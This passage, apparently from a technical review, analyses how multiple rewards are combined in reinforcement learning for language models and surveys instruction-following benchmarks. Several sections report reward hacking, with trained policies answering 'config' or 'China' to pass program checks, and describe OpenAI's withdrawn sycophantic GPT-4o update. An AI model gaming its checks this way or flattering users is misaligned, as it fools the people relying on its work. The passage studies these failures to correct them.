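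Suppose the policy writes four summaries for the clinic. A program scores length as 0 or 1, a judge rates accuracy from 0 to 1, and the two scores have equal weight.

| Summary | Length | Accuracy | Added, then normalised (GRPO) | Normalised, then added (GDPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.6 | +0.75 | +0.16 |
| B | 1 | 0.7 | +0.93 | +0.87 |
| C | 0 | 0.9 | −0.56 | +0.55 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | −1.12 | −1.57 |

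Under GRPO, the sign of the advantage depends only on length, because the length scores are much further apart. GDPO reverses the sign for C, the most accurate summary, which is too long. (The values are those before GDPO's final rescaling.)

The standard deviation is 0.58 for length and 0.14 for accuracy, so GDPO makes accuracy count about four times as much as the plain sum does. A developer who gave accuracy four times the weight under GRPO would get nearly the same advantages for this group. Whether the change is an improvement depends on whether the clinic prefers C to A.

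Liu and colleagues report that normalising the rewards separately improved training on tool calling, where a model has to call outside software with the right arguments in the right format. The policy reached higher rewards for both format and correctness. Both methods used the same rewards, so the gain comes from the normalisation, but it could still be due to better weighting of the rewards rather than to keeping them separate.

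### Separating normalisation from targeting

*AnchorCredit* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested both changes on the same task. A model has to use a product's picture and description to estimate its packaged weight and dimensions and decide whether it can be folded. The model writes out its reasoning, then gives the values in JSON. A program compares each attribute with the true value.

AnchorCredit uses the model's attention, which determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. If the tokens of the final weight estimate draw heavily on a sentence, that sentence gets the advantage for weight. A sentence without a clear link to any attribute keeps the overall advantage.

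In one training response about a pair of earbuds, the model estimated the weight fairly well and got foldability right, but it badly underestimated two of the three dimensions. Ordinary GRPO gave every sentence a credit of +1.62, including the faulty reasoning about size, and GDPO gave every sentence +0.72. AnchorCredit gave −0.30 to the sentences about dimensions, +1.68 to those about weight and +0.72 to those about foldability.

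The table shows results for Qwen3.5-4B. The errors are total absolute errors as a percentage of the total true values, so lower is better. Foldability is measured by F1 score, so higher is better. In Nutrition5k, a second task, the model estimates the fat, carbohydrates and protein in a photographed meal.

| Method | Weight error | Dimension error | Foldability (F1) | Nutrition5k error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
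| GRPO | 30.9 | 22.5 | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| GDPO | 26.2 | 20.5 | 88.3 | 38.7 |
| *Rubrics to Tokens*, adapted | 29.9 | 23.5 | 90.9 | 37.4 |
| GRPO with AnchorCredit | 25.1 | 19.7 | 91.3 | 33.1 |
| GDPO with AnchorCredit | 25.0 | 19.7 | 91.9 | – |

AnchorCredit both normalises each attribute separately and targets sentences, so its lead over GRPO mixes the two effects. The GDPO rows, which show normalisation alone, help to separate them. Normalisation cut the weight error by 4.6 points, and adding targeting cut it by another 1.2. For foldability, normalisation lowered the score slightly, and targeting then raised it by 3.6 points. On Nutrition5k, normalisation alone made the errors worse. Separate normalisation therefore doesn't reliably improve results, which is to be expected because it changes the attributes' weights according to how much their scores happen to vary.

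These differences come from one training run per method. Over three runs, Li and colleagues report an average weight error of 28.4 with GRPO and 26.1 with AnchorCredit, which reduces the gap from 5.7 points to 2.3. If the three include the run in the table, the gap in the other two averaged only about half a point. In that case, GRPO's run in the table was unusually bad, and the 4.6 points for normalisation are probably inflated too. Only the gain on foldability stayed about the same size across the three runs.

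The Nutrition5k result is also fragile. When Li and colleagues repeated the comparison with a differently worded prompt, AnchorCredit did better on carbohydrates and protein but worse on fat, and both methods had an average error of 32.7.

Among the other tasks, the largest gain was in tracking what a user wants through a dialogue. The model got every detail right in 81.3% of cases, up from 75.3% with GRPO. Li and colleagues report no GDPO run on this task, so the effects of normalisation and targeting can't be separated. On extracting event participants from news documents, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

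Li and colleagues also tested where the targeted credit had its effect. When they gave attribute-specific credit only to the final values, the weight error was 30.8, almost the same as GRPO's. When they gave it only to the reasoning sentences, the error was 25.3. The gain, to the extent that it is real, therefore came from tracing an answer back to the reasoning behind it, which is harder than assigning credit to the answer itself.

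The adapted version of *Rubrics to Tokens* did better than GRPO on weight and foldability but worse on dimensions and Nutrition5k. These results are not a fair test of the original method. Li and colleagues' adaptation multiplies each token's relevance by the attribute's reward, then standardises the result within the response. Standardising cancels out the size of the reward, so the relevant tokens get nearly as large a boost when a poor estimate earns 0.1 as when a good one earns 0.9. This signal suits pass-or-fail requirements better than estimates that can be partly right.

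### Where separate credit pays off

Targeting should help most when a response does well on some criteria and badly on others, and these successes and failures occur in different places. Terzolo, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Decomposed Subtasks*, tested this prediction on agents, which are models that act over several turns. After each attempt, the policy grades itself from 1 to 5 on a fixed list of subtasks and identifies the step that decided each one. Training divides the reward between the subtasks in proportion to the grades above 1, so higher self-grades can't raise the total reward. It then concentrates each subtask's credit around the decisive step. With equal subtask weights, the shares would add up to the ordinary advantage, and only the placement of credit would change.

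The score was 11.5 points higher than with ordinary GRPO in ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of science experiments, and 9.8 points higher in FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid with hazards. The differences were within noise on HotpotQA, a question-answering task, and on DeepResearch, where the task is to write long research reports. Terzolo and colleagues had logged how often an attempt did better than its group on one subtask and worse on another, and the gains were largest where this was common.

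The pattern supports a limited form of the credit claim, in which one number per response does little harm unless successes and failures are mixed and spread out. DeepResearch, the task closest to the clinic's because its reward comes partly from a rubric, showed no clear benefit. The size of the gains, 11.5 and 9.8 points, is weaker evidence because the method also lets the policy retry its worst attempts and trains it on the successful retries. The gains are over GRPO without retries, so they can't be attributed to the subtasks alone.

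### Training on a few criteria at a time

Another way to stop criteria from obscuring each other is to reward them at different times. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards*, Lan, Xiong and colleagues (2026) group rubric criteria by meaning and optimise one group at a time. A search procedure chooses the next group based on how well the policy is doing. All tokens in a response still share one advantage, so the method is relevant to the combination claim but not the credit claim.

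Lan and colleagues explain their gains over fixed weighted sums by arguing that combining rewards shrinks their variance. Suppose a policy meets each of four criteria half the time, independently. The score on one criterion has a standard deviation of 0.5, but the average of the four has one of only 0.25, so the responses' scores differ less. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, restores the scale but not the information, since each criterion still accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the total. Rewarding one criterion at a time avoids this mixing, but the policy may neglect the others in the meantime. The gains could also come from the search procedure, which sets priorities when it chooses the next group. A gain from better priorities would not show that the sum had hidden anything.

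Motwani and colleagues add criteria gradually instead of alternating between them. They start with one and introduce another every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the earlier ones split the other half equally. They chose the interval after training policies on one criterion each. The score on that criterion kept rising, but the overall quality of the stories peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

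Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction, with a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. On their main test, FictionBench, the resulting policy's stories beat the original model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a policy trained on ordinary rubric scores. However, the method also changes how the judge works. In the baseline, the judge scores each story, but in the new method it compares two stories on one criterion at a time, and a story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. They tested the two changes separately.

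| | Judge scores each story | Judge compares pairs |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria from the start | 57.5% | 69.6% |
| Criteria added gradually | 55.7% | 73.9% |

Comparing pairs accounts for most of the gain. Adding criteria gradually didn't help when the judge scored stories individually, but it added 4.3 points when the judge compared them. FictionBench uses 280 comparisons per evaluation, so the margin of error is at least five points, and the 4.3-point difference could be chance. Two other orders of the criteria did better, at 79.6% and 81.0%, which makes some benefit from the gradual approach more likely. Professional annotators preferred the new policy's stories 70.5% of the time, but they compared them only with the original model's, so their judgements don't show how much each change contributed.

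The results on health questions were different. Motwani and colleagues used 13 general criteria drawn from HealthBench's rubrics and measured the improvement over the original model. Training on ordinary rubric scores improved the model by 8.3 points. Gradually adding criteria raised the gain to 13.4 points, and comparing pairs as well raised it to 14.6. On the subset of HealthBench whose criteria several doctors had confirmed, the three gains were 7.5, 23.9 and 25.4 points.

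Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria, such as whether a response lists a treatment's side effects, are easier to score one response at a time than the quality of a plot, so comparisons add less. This makes the health result the better evidence for the combination claim. Most of the gain came from changing when each criterion counted, while the judge's method stayed the same and the rewards remained single numbers. The result doesn't show which part of the schedule helped. The policy may have learned each new criterion better because half the reward depended on it, or it may have had less time to exploit the judge's weaknesses on any fixed set of criteria, the explanation Motwani and colleagues emphasise.

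## Experiments in which separately scored goals still interfere

Constraint interference can persist even when each goal is scored separately, so an overall score that hides which goal failed is not its only cause. Lu and Jiang trained models on mathematics problems with separate rewards for correct answers, brevity and clarity. In most runs on two of their three main models, accuracy still fell while another goal improved.

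### Accuracy, brevity and clarity

Lu and Jiang trained three models, Qwen3-1.7B and two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B (one of them instruction-tuned), on problems from MATH-500. They compared nine existing ways of combining the rewards. Five produce one score, for example with a weighted sum or the Tchebycheff rule. The other four compute a gradient for each goal and then combine the gradients, so the goals stay separate until the update.

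A run shows interference if one goal falls from its peak by more than noise would explain, and by more than 15% of its range, while another goal improves. Counting the runs that used Lu and Jiang's own method, 19 of the 30 runs met this definition, including 18 of the 20 on Qwen2.5. Accuracy was always the goal that fell. The largest loss on Qwen2.5 was 42 points from the peak, under MGDA, one of the methods that keep the gradients separate.

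The definition compares a goal's value with its peak, not its starting value. Under a plain weighted sum, the accuracy of the base version of Qwen2.5 rose from about 2% to 50%, then fell to 36%, which is below its peak but still far above where it started.

To check whether the other goals caused this, Lu and Jiang also trained the model on accuracy alone. Accuracy peaked at about 59%, then fell 5.9 points late in training to finish at 53.5%. When the model trained on all three goals, accuracy peaked at about 50% and fell 14.1 points to 35.9%. The other goals therefore lowered the peak and account for a little over half of the 14.1-point fall.

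Other tasks gave similar results. On a programming test, the share of correct programs fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19. On XSum, a set of news articles to summarise, the summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about four, and their faithfulness to the article rose while their coverage of it fell from 0.24 to 0.05.

The result on IFEval, the test closest to the clinic's instruction, is much weaker. The score for following requirements rose by 0.19 and helpfulness fell by 0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across three runs.

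### Why one model escaped

Brevity and accuracy may conflict in mathematics, because a model that writes less has less room to reason. But the conflict can be avoided, since Qwen3-1.7B improved on all three goals under eight of the ten methods. Under the plain weighted sum, however, its responses shrank to about 210 tokens and its accuracy fell 20 points from its peak. Size doesn't explain the difference between the models, because accuracy also fell on every model with 7 or 8 billion parameters except Qwen3-8B.

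Lu and Jiang suggest that training can stall at a compromise when the model rarely writes the best response. They derive a condition under which the total score keeps improving towards its maximum. The condition is easier to meet when the best response is already likely, but it is hard to apply to long responses. If each of 200 tokens has a probability of 90%, the whole response has a probability of less than one in a billion, so the term meant to satisfy the condition is tiny for almost any model. Even when the condition holds, it guarantees progress only on the total, and the score for an individual goal can still fall. Both Qwen3 models did well, so something in that family's earlier training may be the better explanation.

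The covariance law also doesn't fully explain the loss of accuracy. On MATH-500, fewer than 1% of training prompts showed the negative covariance that predicts a fall in accuracy, yet accuracy on the test problems fell. Lu and Jiang point out that the law covers only one update at a time, but that can't fully account for the mismatch, because a long decline is a series of single updates.

Overfitting could produce this pattern. The training set has only 300 problems, and an earlier version of the preprint lists a batch size of 32. At that size, 560 steps would go through every problem about 60 times. The policy could keep improving on those problems while getting worse on new ones. Overfitting alone wouldn't explain why accuracy fell further with three goals than with one, but the extra goals may have made the overfitting worse.

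### Raising the weight of a goal that falls behind

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, gives a goal more weight when its covariance gets too low. For each prompt, it measures how a goal's reward varies with the advantages that drive the update. It averages these covariances over the batch, keeps a running average across steps, and compares that average with a target:

deficit = max(0, target − running average),

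new weight = old weight × e^(rate × deficit).

If the target for accuracy is 0.20, the running average is 0.10 and the rate is 0.1, the weight on accuracy grows by about 1% in that step. With a positive target, COVER can raise a goal's weight before the covariance turns negative. The policy still trains on a weighted sum, so each response gets one number.

With the highest target tried on the base version of Qwen2.5, accuracy fell by 10.1 points instead of 14.9 and ended at 43.5% instead of 35.8%. Some of this gain came at the expense of brevity, whose score dropped from 0.96 to 0.86. The covariance never reached that target, so COVER raised the weight on accuracy at every step until that weight made up 74% of the total. A target within the covariance's usual range gave no improvement. The benefit may therefore come from steadily giving accuracy more weight, which a developer could do without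 measuring covariances.

COVER doesn't remove the interference. With COVER, accuracy fell 12 points on the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5, compared with 16 under the plain sum, and the XSum summaries still collapsed. On IFEval, COVER's results were within 0.03 of the plain sum's on every goal.

An earlier method, from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025), adjusts the weights during training. The policy quickly learned to be brief, and the weight on brevity settled at about 0.2, while the weight on accuracy kept growing because accuracy was harder to learn. But in Lu and Jiang's comparison, this method also lost at least 10 points of accuracy on both versions of Qwen2.5.

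### When nothing scores the answer itself

In those experiments, accuracy fell even though it had its own score. A requirement with no score is even less protected, as when programs check the form of a response but nothing checks whether it answers the request.

Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3, an 8B model, with GRPO on ordinary requests with hard requirements attached, using their weighted sum of program checks as the reward. They tested the trained model on IFEval, the ordinary requests in AlpacaEval, and their own IFBench (policy test). This last test has 300 prompts and 58 types of requirement that don't appear in training, such as writing two statements for every question.

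| Reward | IFEval | IFBench (policy test) | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Program checks | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Program checks and a general reward model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Training on program checks alone raised both scores for following requirements but cut the AlpacaEval score by more than a third. Pyatkin and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 rate the responses to IFEval and IFBench prompts after removing the added requirements from the prompts. It rated the starting policy's responses higher than the trained policy's. One prompt asked how far a flower shop should cut its prices to earn the most and required certain words, including "interview" at least five times. The trained policy printed the required words over and over.

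*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in five model configurations: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without reasoning, and Tülu 3 8B. They trained on about 95,000 prompts with one to five hard requirements each. GPT-5.6 Sol rated how well each response answered the request, from 1 to 10. The table gives averages over the five configurations on IFBench (policy test). CALIF is their method.

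| Reward | Requirements met | Answer quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 26.98% | 4.51 |
| Program checks | 44.93% | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64% | 4.59 |

One prompt asked what a piece of code does and required that the response use no word more than five times. The starting policy explained the code and met the word limit. After training on program checks alone, the policy answered "config", which also met the limit.

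Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts where the policy met the requirements both before and after training. A difficult requirement could lower quality, because a response that can't repeat words may have to be short. But on these prompts the starting policy had met the same requirements with better answers, so the requirements didn't force the loss.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment that trained Qwen2.5-7B with an all-or-nothing reward on IFTrain, the training requirements released by Pyatkin and colleagues. The median answer shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180 and to 18 by step 390. By then, 38% of responses both had fewer than 30 words and earned at least 80% of the maximum reward. One prompt asked for a chapter of alternate history about China's 1911 revolution, with no word used more than four times. The full response was "China", and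 it earned full marks.

One of the three studies summed its checks, one averaged them, and one used an all-or-nothing rule, so the combination rule isn't the common cause. The failure also doesn't depend on a Bradley-Terry model, because programs supplied the whole reward. Even if those programs measured every requirement they covered without error, the policy could still ignore the request.

### Using the starting policy's own answers

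CALIF checks whether a response resembles an answer to the request. It removes the hard requirements from the prompt, then computes the response's average log probability per token under a frozen copy of the starting policy. "Config" is an unlikely answer to a request to explain some code, so it gets a low value.

When Yoon and colleagues simply rewarded a high value, Qwen3-1.7B found another way to cheat, writing long, repetitive responses whose next words were easy to predict. CALIF therefore sets a lower and an upper limit on the value for each prompt, using two responses the policy writes before training. The lower limit is the value of its response to the full prompt, and the upper limit is the value of its response to the request without the requirements. Both values are computed without the requirements.

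When the lower limit is below the upper one, the reward is

- the share of checks passed, if the response's value is below the lower limit;
- the same share plus 0.1, if the value is between the limits and the response passes at least one check;
- 0, if the value is above the upper limit.

Suppose the limits for the clinic's prompt are −1.5 and −0.9. A summary at −1.2 that passes all three program checks earns 1.1. An empty phrase at −5 that passes them earns 1.0, and a repetitive text at −0.4 earns nothing. A useful summary at −1.2 that fails only on length earns 0.77, less than the empty phrase. The 0.1 bonus therefore matters most when several responses in a group pass the same checks. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which can then turn a 0.1 difference in reward into a large difference in advantage.

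Results for Qwen3-1.7B show that both limits are necessary.

| Reward | Requirements met | Answer quality | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 22.2% | 3.98 | 485 |
| Program checks | 41.4% | 2.16 | 152 |
| Program checks and a bonus for high probability | 36.8% | 1.91 | 1,677 |
| CALIF without the lower limit | 43.0% | 2.16 | 106 |
| CALIF without the upper limit | 30.7% | 3.51 | 780 |
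| CALIF | 28.8% | 4.01 | 550 |

A stronger KL penalty was no substitute, because it prevented most of the learning. At the setting that preserved quality, the policy met only 23.0% of the requirements.

Averaged over the five configurations, CALIF kept only about 43% of the improvement in requirements met, although some of the improvement it gave up came from responses like "config". On three benchmarks that also cover soft requirements, CALIF beat the starting policies in 40 of 45 comparisons, while training on program checks alone did so in 14.

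CALIF can't detect whether an answer is correct, so a fluent summary with the wrong diagnosis could easily fall between the two limits. It mainly prevents training from destroying answers that the starting policy could already write.

### Turning the request into criteria

Goldstein and colleagues instead score the content of the answer along with the other requirements. Their training set, LIFT-Train, asks for documents on given topics. Programs check requirements such as the language or the number of times a word appears, and a language model judges whether the text covers the required content. During training on these tasks, the same Qwen2.5-7B model's median answer stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no sampled response with fewer than 30 words received a high score.

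Longer answers are natural when the task is to write a document. For a closer comparison, Goldstein and colleagues trained on a version with short prompts like those in IFTrain, and again the answers didn't collapse. The topics and the all-or-nothing rule still differed, but that rule is unlikely to explain the result because failures also occurred when program checks were summed or averaged.

They also write that a response meeting every formatting requirement but containing no meaningful document would score close to zero. Their scoring formula doesn't support this, because it puts 90% of the weight on all the requirements other than the outline, including the program-checked ones. If half of these requirements are program-checked, a response with no useful content could still get about 45% of the marks. The content criteria seem to have worked because the policy could score higher by writing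 the document, even though it could get a substantial score without it.

The improvement was also narrow. LIFT-Train raised the model's score on its own benchmark from 42.3% to 82.2%, but by no more than 1.1 points on four others. It raised the IFBench (policy test) score only from 27.0% to 27.8%, while IFTrain raised it to 43.0%. LIFT-Train avoided the empty answers but taught the model little about unfamiliar hard requirements.

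### What a general preference score adds

A developer who can't write criteria for every request can use a general reward model to judge the rest of the answer. Such models are poor at detecting a broken word limit, but on RewardBench 2 they usually detected when a response answered the wrong question. Programs are good at checking word limits but poor at detecting that second kind of error.

Pyatkin and colleagues combined the two. If a response earned any reward V from the program checks, they looked at its score S from an 8B reward model trained on general preferences:

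reward = V + 1, if V > 0 and S > 7;

reward = V − 0.5, if V > 0 and S ≤ 7;

reward = V, if V ≤ 0.

With one requirement worth one point, a good answer that meets it earns 2, a poor answer that meets it earns 0.5, and any answer that misses it earns 0. In this case, quality can't make up for a missed requirement, but it greatly changes the score of answers that meet the requirement.

Adding the reward model recovered 84% of the loss on AlpacaEval but erased more than half of the gain on IFEval and about three quarters of the gain on IFBench (policy test). The comparison isn't exact, because the combined run sampled fewer responses per prompt and its scores come from step 1,100. AlpacaEval also measures overall preference, which the reward model was trained to predict.

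Yoon and colleagues got a similar result when they replaced CALIF's bonus with one for responses that a language model, used as an overall judge, rated above its average. With a 30B judge, answer quality was 5.43 for Tülu 3, against 5.23 under CALIF, and 5.32 for the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, against 4.95. But the share of requirements that the policies met was two to three percentage points lower. The judge used the same rating prompt in training as in the evaluation, so the new bonus probably had an advantage on quality.

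Goldstein and colleagues object that a general score rates overall quality without separating the requested task from the added requirements. Their own approach needs a judge that can check content, and the judge worked reasonably well only when the question was narrow. Its F1 agreement with people was 0.73 when it was given one criterion and only the relevant part of the document, but 0.54 when it was given the full prompt and document. The study compared the method only with program checks, so it doesn't show whether the method works better than program checks combined with a reward model.

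Optimizing a general score too far can also do harm. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied rewards that combine several reward models and found that, past a certain point, a higher reward was associated with worse human ratings. Their method adjusts each model's weight during training to keep its score within the range where it is still useful. Pyatkin and colleagues' threshold has a similar advantage, because raising a response's preference score beyond 7 adds nothing to its reward.

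## Failures and training choices observed in finished models

If constraint interference is common, its effects should be visible in finished models. The usual evidence is that models completely follow fewer instructions as the number of requirements grows, but this would happen even without interference. If a model meets each requirement 90% of the time, independently of the others, it will meet all of them 59% of the time when there are five and 35% of the time when there are ten.

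*AGENTIF* (2025), a benchmark of instructions for AI agents, averages about 11.9 requirements per instruction. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that the best model tested followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely. Even a model that had a 90% chance of meeting each requirement, independently of the others, would completely follow only about 29%.

Showing interference requires more than this. One sign would be a joint success rate below the product of the separate rates, which would mean that a model that meets one requirement is less likely to meet another. Another would be a model meeting a requirement less often when the instruction includes others than when it includes only that one. Paunova's 78% figure is not based on either comparison.

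### Rates measured alone and together

Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) made both comparisons in *When Instructions Multiply*. They took 216 tasks from IFEval and wrote ten versions of each, with one to ten requirements. They drew the requirements from 15 types, excluded combinations that conflict, and checked every response with programs. They needed programs because GPT-4o, used as a judge, passed 66% of the responses to prompts with ten requirements, when only 21% met all ten.

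The table shows five of the models. Each prediction is the average rate raised to the tenth power, as if the requirements were independent and equally difficult.

| Model | Rate with one requirement | Rate with ten | Predicted from the rate with one | Predicted from the rate with ten | Met all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, high reasoning effort | 100% | 98% | 100% | 82% | 78% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 60% | 48% | 48% |
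| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 96% | 92% | 66% | 43% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 54% | 20% | 21% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 60% | 6% | 2% |

When the success rate for each requirement is measured on prompts with ten requirements, the product of those rates nearly matches the rate of meeting all ten at once. The small shortfalls aren't evidence of interference, because when some requirements are harder than others, the product is lower than it would be if every requirement had the average success rate.

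Harada and colleagues repeated the calculation with a separate rate for each type of requirement. Predictions of how often a model would meet all ten requirements were off by an average of 34 percentage points across six models when the rates came from requirements measured alone, and by 2 points when they came from requirements measured together. With five requirements, the errors were 21 and 4 points. The 2-point error makes the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because three of the six models almost never met all ten requirements, which makes their results easy to predict.

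The failures are therefore close to independent of one another, but models meet each requirement less often when the prompt includes others. The size of that drop is uncertain because Harada and colleagues' training data has only about seven single-requirement prompts for each type, so the success rates for requirements given alone are noisy.

Their second benchmark, 500 programming problems with up to six style rules, has about 40 such prompts for each rule and shows the same pattern. Much of the drop came from the rule limiting lines to 79 characters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed it 97% of the time when it was the only rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. Gemini 1.5 Pro fell from 99% to 20%.

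Another rule requires the MIT License notice, a block of standard text. A model that copies the notice in long lines breaks the length rule, which could explain the collapse, although Harada and colleagues don't test this. If so, the two rules interfere, but a model can meet both by splitting the notice into shorter lines. GPT-4o met all six rules on 68% of the problems.

### Current models

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) ran a larger test on 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus. Each prompt is a request for a short text that meets one to 12 requirements from a pool of 36, such as an exact number of paragraphs or a letter to avoid. A program rejects combinations that no text could satisfy.

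GPT-5.5 did best, meeting 80% of all requirements, but when prompts had seven requirements, it met all of them on fewer than half of the prompts. Twelve of the 15 models fell below half at three requirements or fewer. Some scores may be too low because Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models often left out the tags that mark the answer, so the program checked their entire output.

To test for interference, Vasileva measured how often models failed pairs of requirements together. The measure, φ, is 1 if a model always meets or misses both, 0 if the results are unrelated, and −1 if it always meets exactly one. Trade-offs between requirements would make φ negative. Across 601 pairs, the average was +0.067, and only one pair had a negative φ.

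The highest values, around 0.5, come from pairs that depend on the same feature of the text. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences also fails an acrostic, which needs one sentence for each letter. Vasileva also tested vision models in an earlier version of the study and found a φ of 0.89, because a model that misread the image tended to fail everything. The measure can therefore detect strong dependence.

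As in the earlier study, though, models met each requirement less often as the number of requirements grew. The average rate was about 72% with one requirement and 41% with eight. Success rates fell from their initial level twice as fast for requirements about structure as for those about words. Models nearly always avoided a forbidden word, however many other requirements there were.

Vasileva also compares joint success with a product of separate rates, but this comparison doesn't test independence. The two differ by 26 points even for prompts with one requirement, where they should be equal, probably because the separate rates are averages over prompts with one to 12 requirements.

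Averages pooled across models can also make requirements seem to help each other even when each model meets them independently. With eight requirements, models met 41% of them on average and met all eight on 5.7% of prompts. If every model had met each requirement independently 41% of the time, they would have met all eight on less than 0.1% of prompts. Differences between models could produce a gap this large. If one model met 80% of requirements independently and another met 1%, their average rate would also be about 41%, but they would meet all eight on about 8% of prompts on average.

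*ComplexIF* spreads up to three requirements, each checked by a program, over a conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of 14 models, met all of them on 48% of tasks. With three requirements, most models' success rates fell to about a third of what they were with one. A model that succeeds 41% of the time with one requirement would therefore succeed about 14% of the time with three, twice the 7% expected if success on each requirement were independent.

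A joint success rate above the product of the individual success rates is the opposite of what a trade-off between requirements would produce. However, the benchmark keeps only tasks that GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 solved at least once in eight attempts, which probably removes the hardest combinations. Some tasks may also be hard in every respect, so models tend to fail several of their requirements together.

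Differences in task difficulty could hide a real trade-off in any of these studies. A more direct test would sample many responses to the same prompt and check whether those that meet the word limit are less accurate. This would measure the covariance that Lu and Jiang's theory depends on, but these benchmarks mostly score one response per prompt.

### Why a requirement suffers when others are present

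Conflicts between requirements are one explanation for why performance declines as instructions are added. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy, 2025) tested prompts with up to ten instructions and scored how much the instructions conflicted. It reports that conflict increases with the number of instructions and is an important factor in the decline. But conflicting instructions would make the task harder for a model regardless of the reward used to train it.

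Models also do worse with more instructions even when the instructions cannot conflict. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a list of independent rules, each of which replaced one word with another. Accuracy fell as the list grew, dropping below 95% after about 37 rules. This suggests that models generally have difficulty keeping track of many instructions.

The kind of requirement matters as well as the number. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models by asking them to write a business report containing up to 500 specified words. With all 500 required, the best model included 68% of them.

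Newer models do much better. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*, an unreviewed company blog post, describes a repeat of the test in May 2026. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the required words even when there were 5,000. In Vasileva's test, the same model usually missed at least one requirement once there were seven. The tests count success differently, since a report with 99% of 5,000 words still misses 50 of them. A required word can also go almost anywhere in a long report, while a required sentence count constrains the whole text.

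The order of requirements has a less consistent effect. Kutomanov reports that in Jaroslawicz and colleagues' experiment, models missed late requirements noticeably more often than early ones in lists of 150 to 200, but the difference disappeared in much longer lists. Kutomanov also describes a test in which GPT-4 favoured words early in a list and Llama 3 8B favoured late ones. Vasileva shuffled the requirements and found that position had almost no effect. In *ComplexIF*, models broke requirements from early in the conversation no more often than recent ones.

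Position effects are hard to attribute to a reward that adds up separate checks, because each check counts the same wherever its requirement appears in the prompt. Some failures also disappear when only the prompt changes. In another experiment that Kutomanov describes, three models answered questions about images while requirements accumulated over up to 20 turns. Repeating all the requirements at the end raised the share the models met by 22 points on average. The models could already meet many of the requirements they had missed, but they first had to find them in the conversation.

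When Vasileva gave a model five attempts at each prompt and counted the best one, the model could handle one or two more requirements before its success rate fell below half. Planning the response in advance made no difference. If a model sometimes writes a response that meets every requirement, training on a single reward can make such responses more common.

Models do show consistent priorities when requirements contradict each other. Vasileva included prompts that no response could satisfy, such as one that bans the letter "e" and requires the word "telephone". All 15 models tended to include the required word and break the ban. This resembles the compromises that critics of single scores describe, but here the models could not avoid compromising.

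A requirement can also damage the answer without causing a failure these programs would record. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), two small models had to avoid something simple, such as commas or bullet points. They complied about 95% of the time, but the quality of their answers collapsed even when they did. Llama 3.1 8B complied least often when it had to avoid colons (66%), because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:". This suggests that it relied on layouts learned in training. Training on program checks alone can also produce compliant but useless answers, as it did in the *LIFT* experiment. However, the compliance figures don't show what caused the collapse in these two models.

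None of these studies compares otherwise similar models trained on different rewards. The models differ in size, data and training methods, and developers often don't publish the details. The studies can show that models follow a requirement less well when others are present, but not that a single training score is the cause.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI has described a case in which combining rewards seems to have gone wrong. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

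OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed memory and used fresher data.

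Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It also says user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

A weighted sum can produce this result even if no existing signal changes. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, while user feedback scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. With a weight of 1 on the main signal and 0.3 on feedback, the candid answer leads by 0.05. Raising the feedback weight to 0.5 puts the flattering answer ahead by the same amount.

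The account therefore supports the crowding-out part of the combination claim for a model that millions of people used. But OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removes one change at a time. It also doesn't publish the weights or say how it combined the signals. Since memory and data changed too, the new reward may account for only part of the problem.

It is also unclear whether keeping the signals separate would have helped. A thumbs-up records an overall reaction, and users may give one because an answer flatters them. This measurement problem would remain if the signal had its own score, and OpenAI would still have had to decide how much that score should count. OpenAI also had no test for sycophancy before the release, although some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

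### Recipes that developers have published

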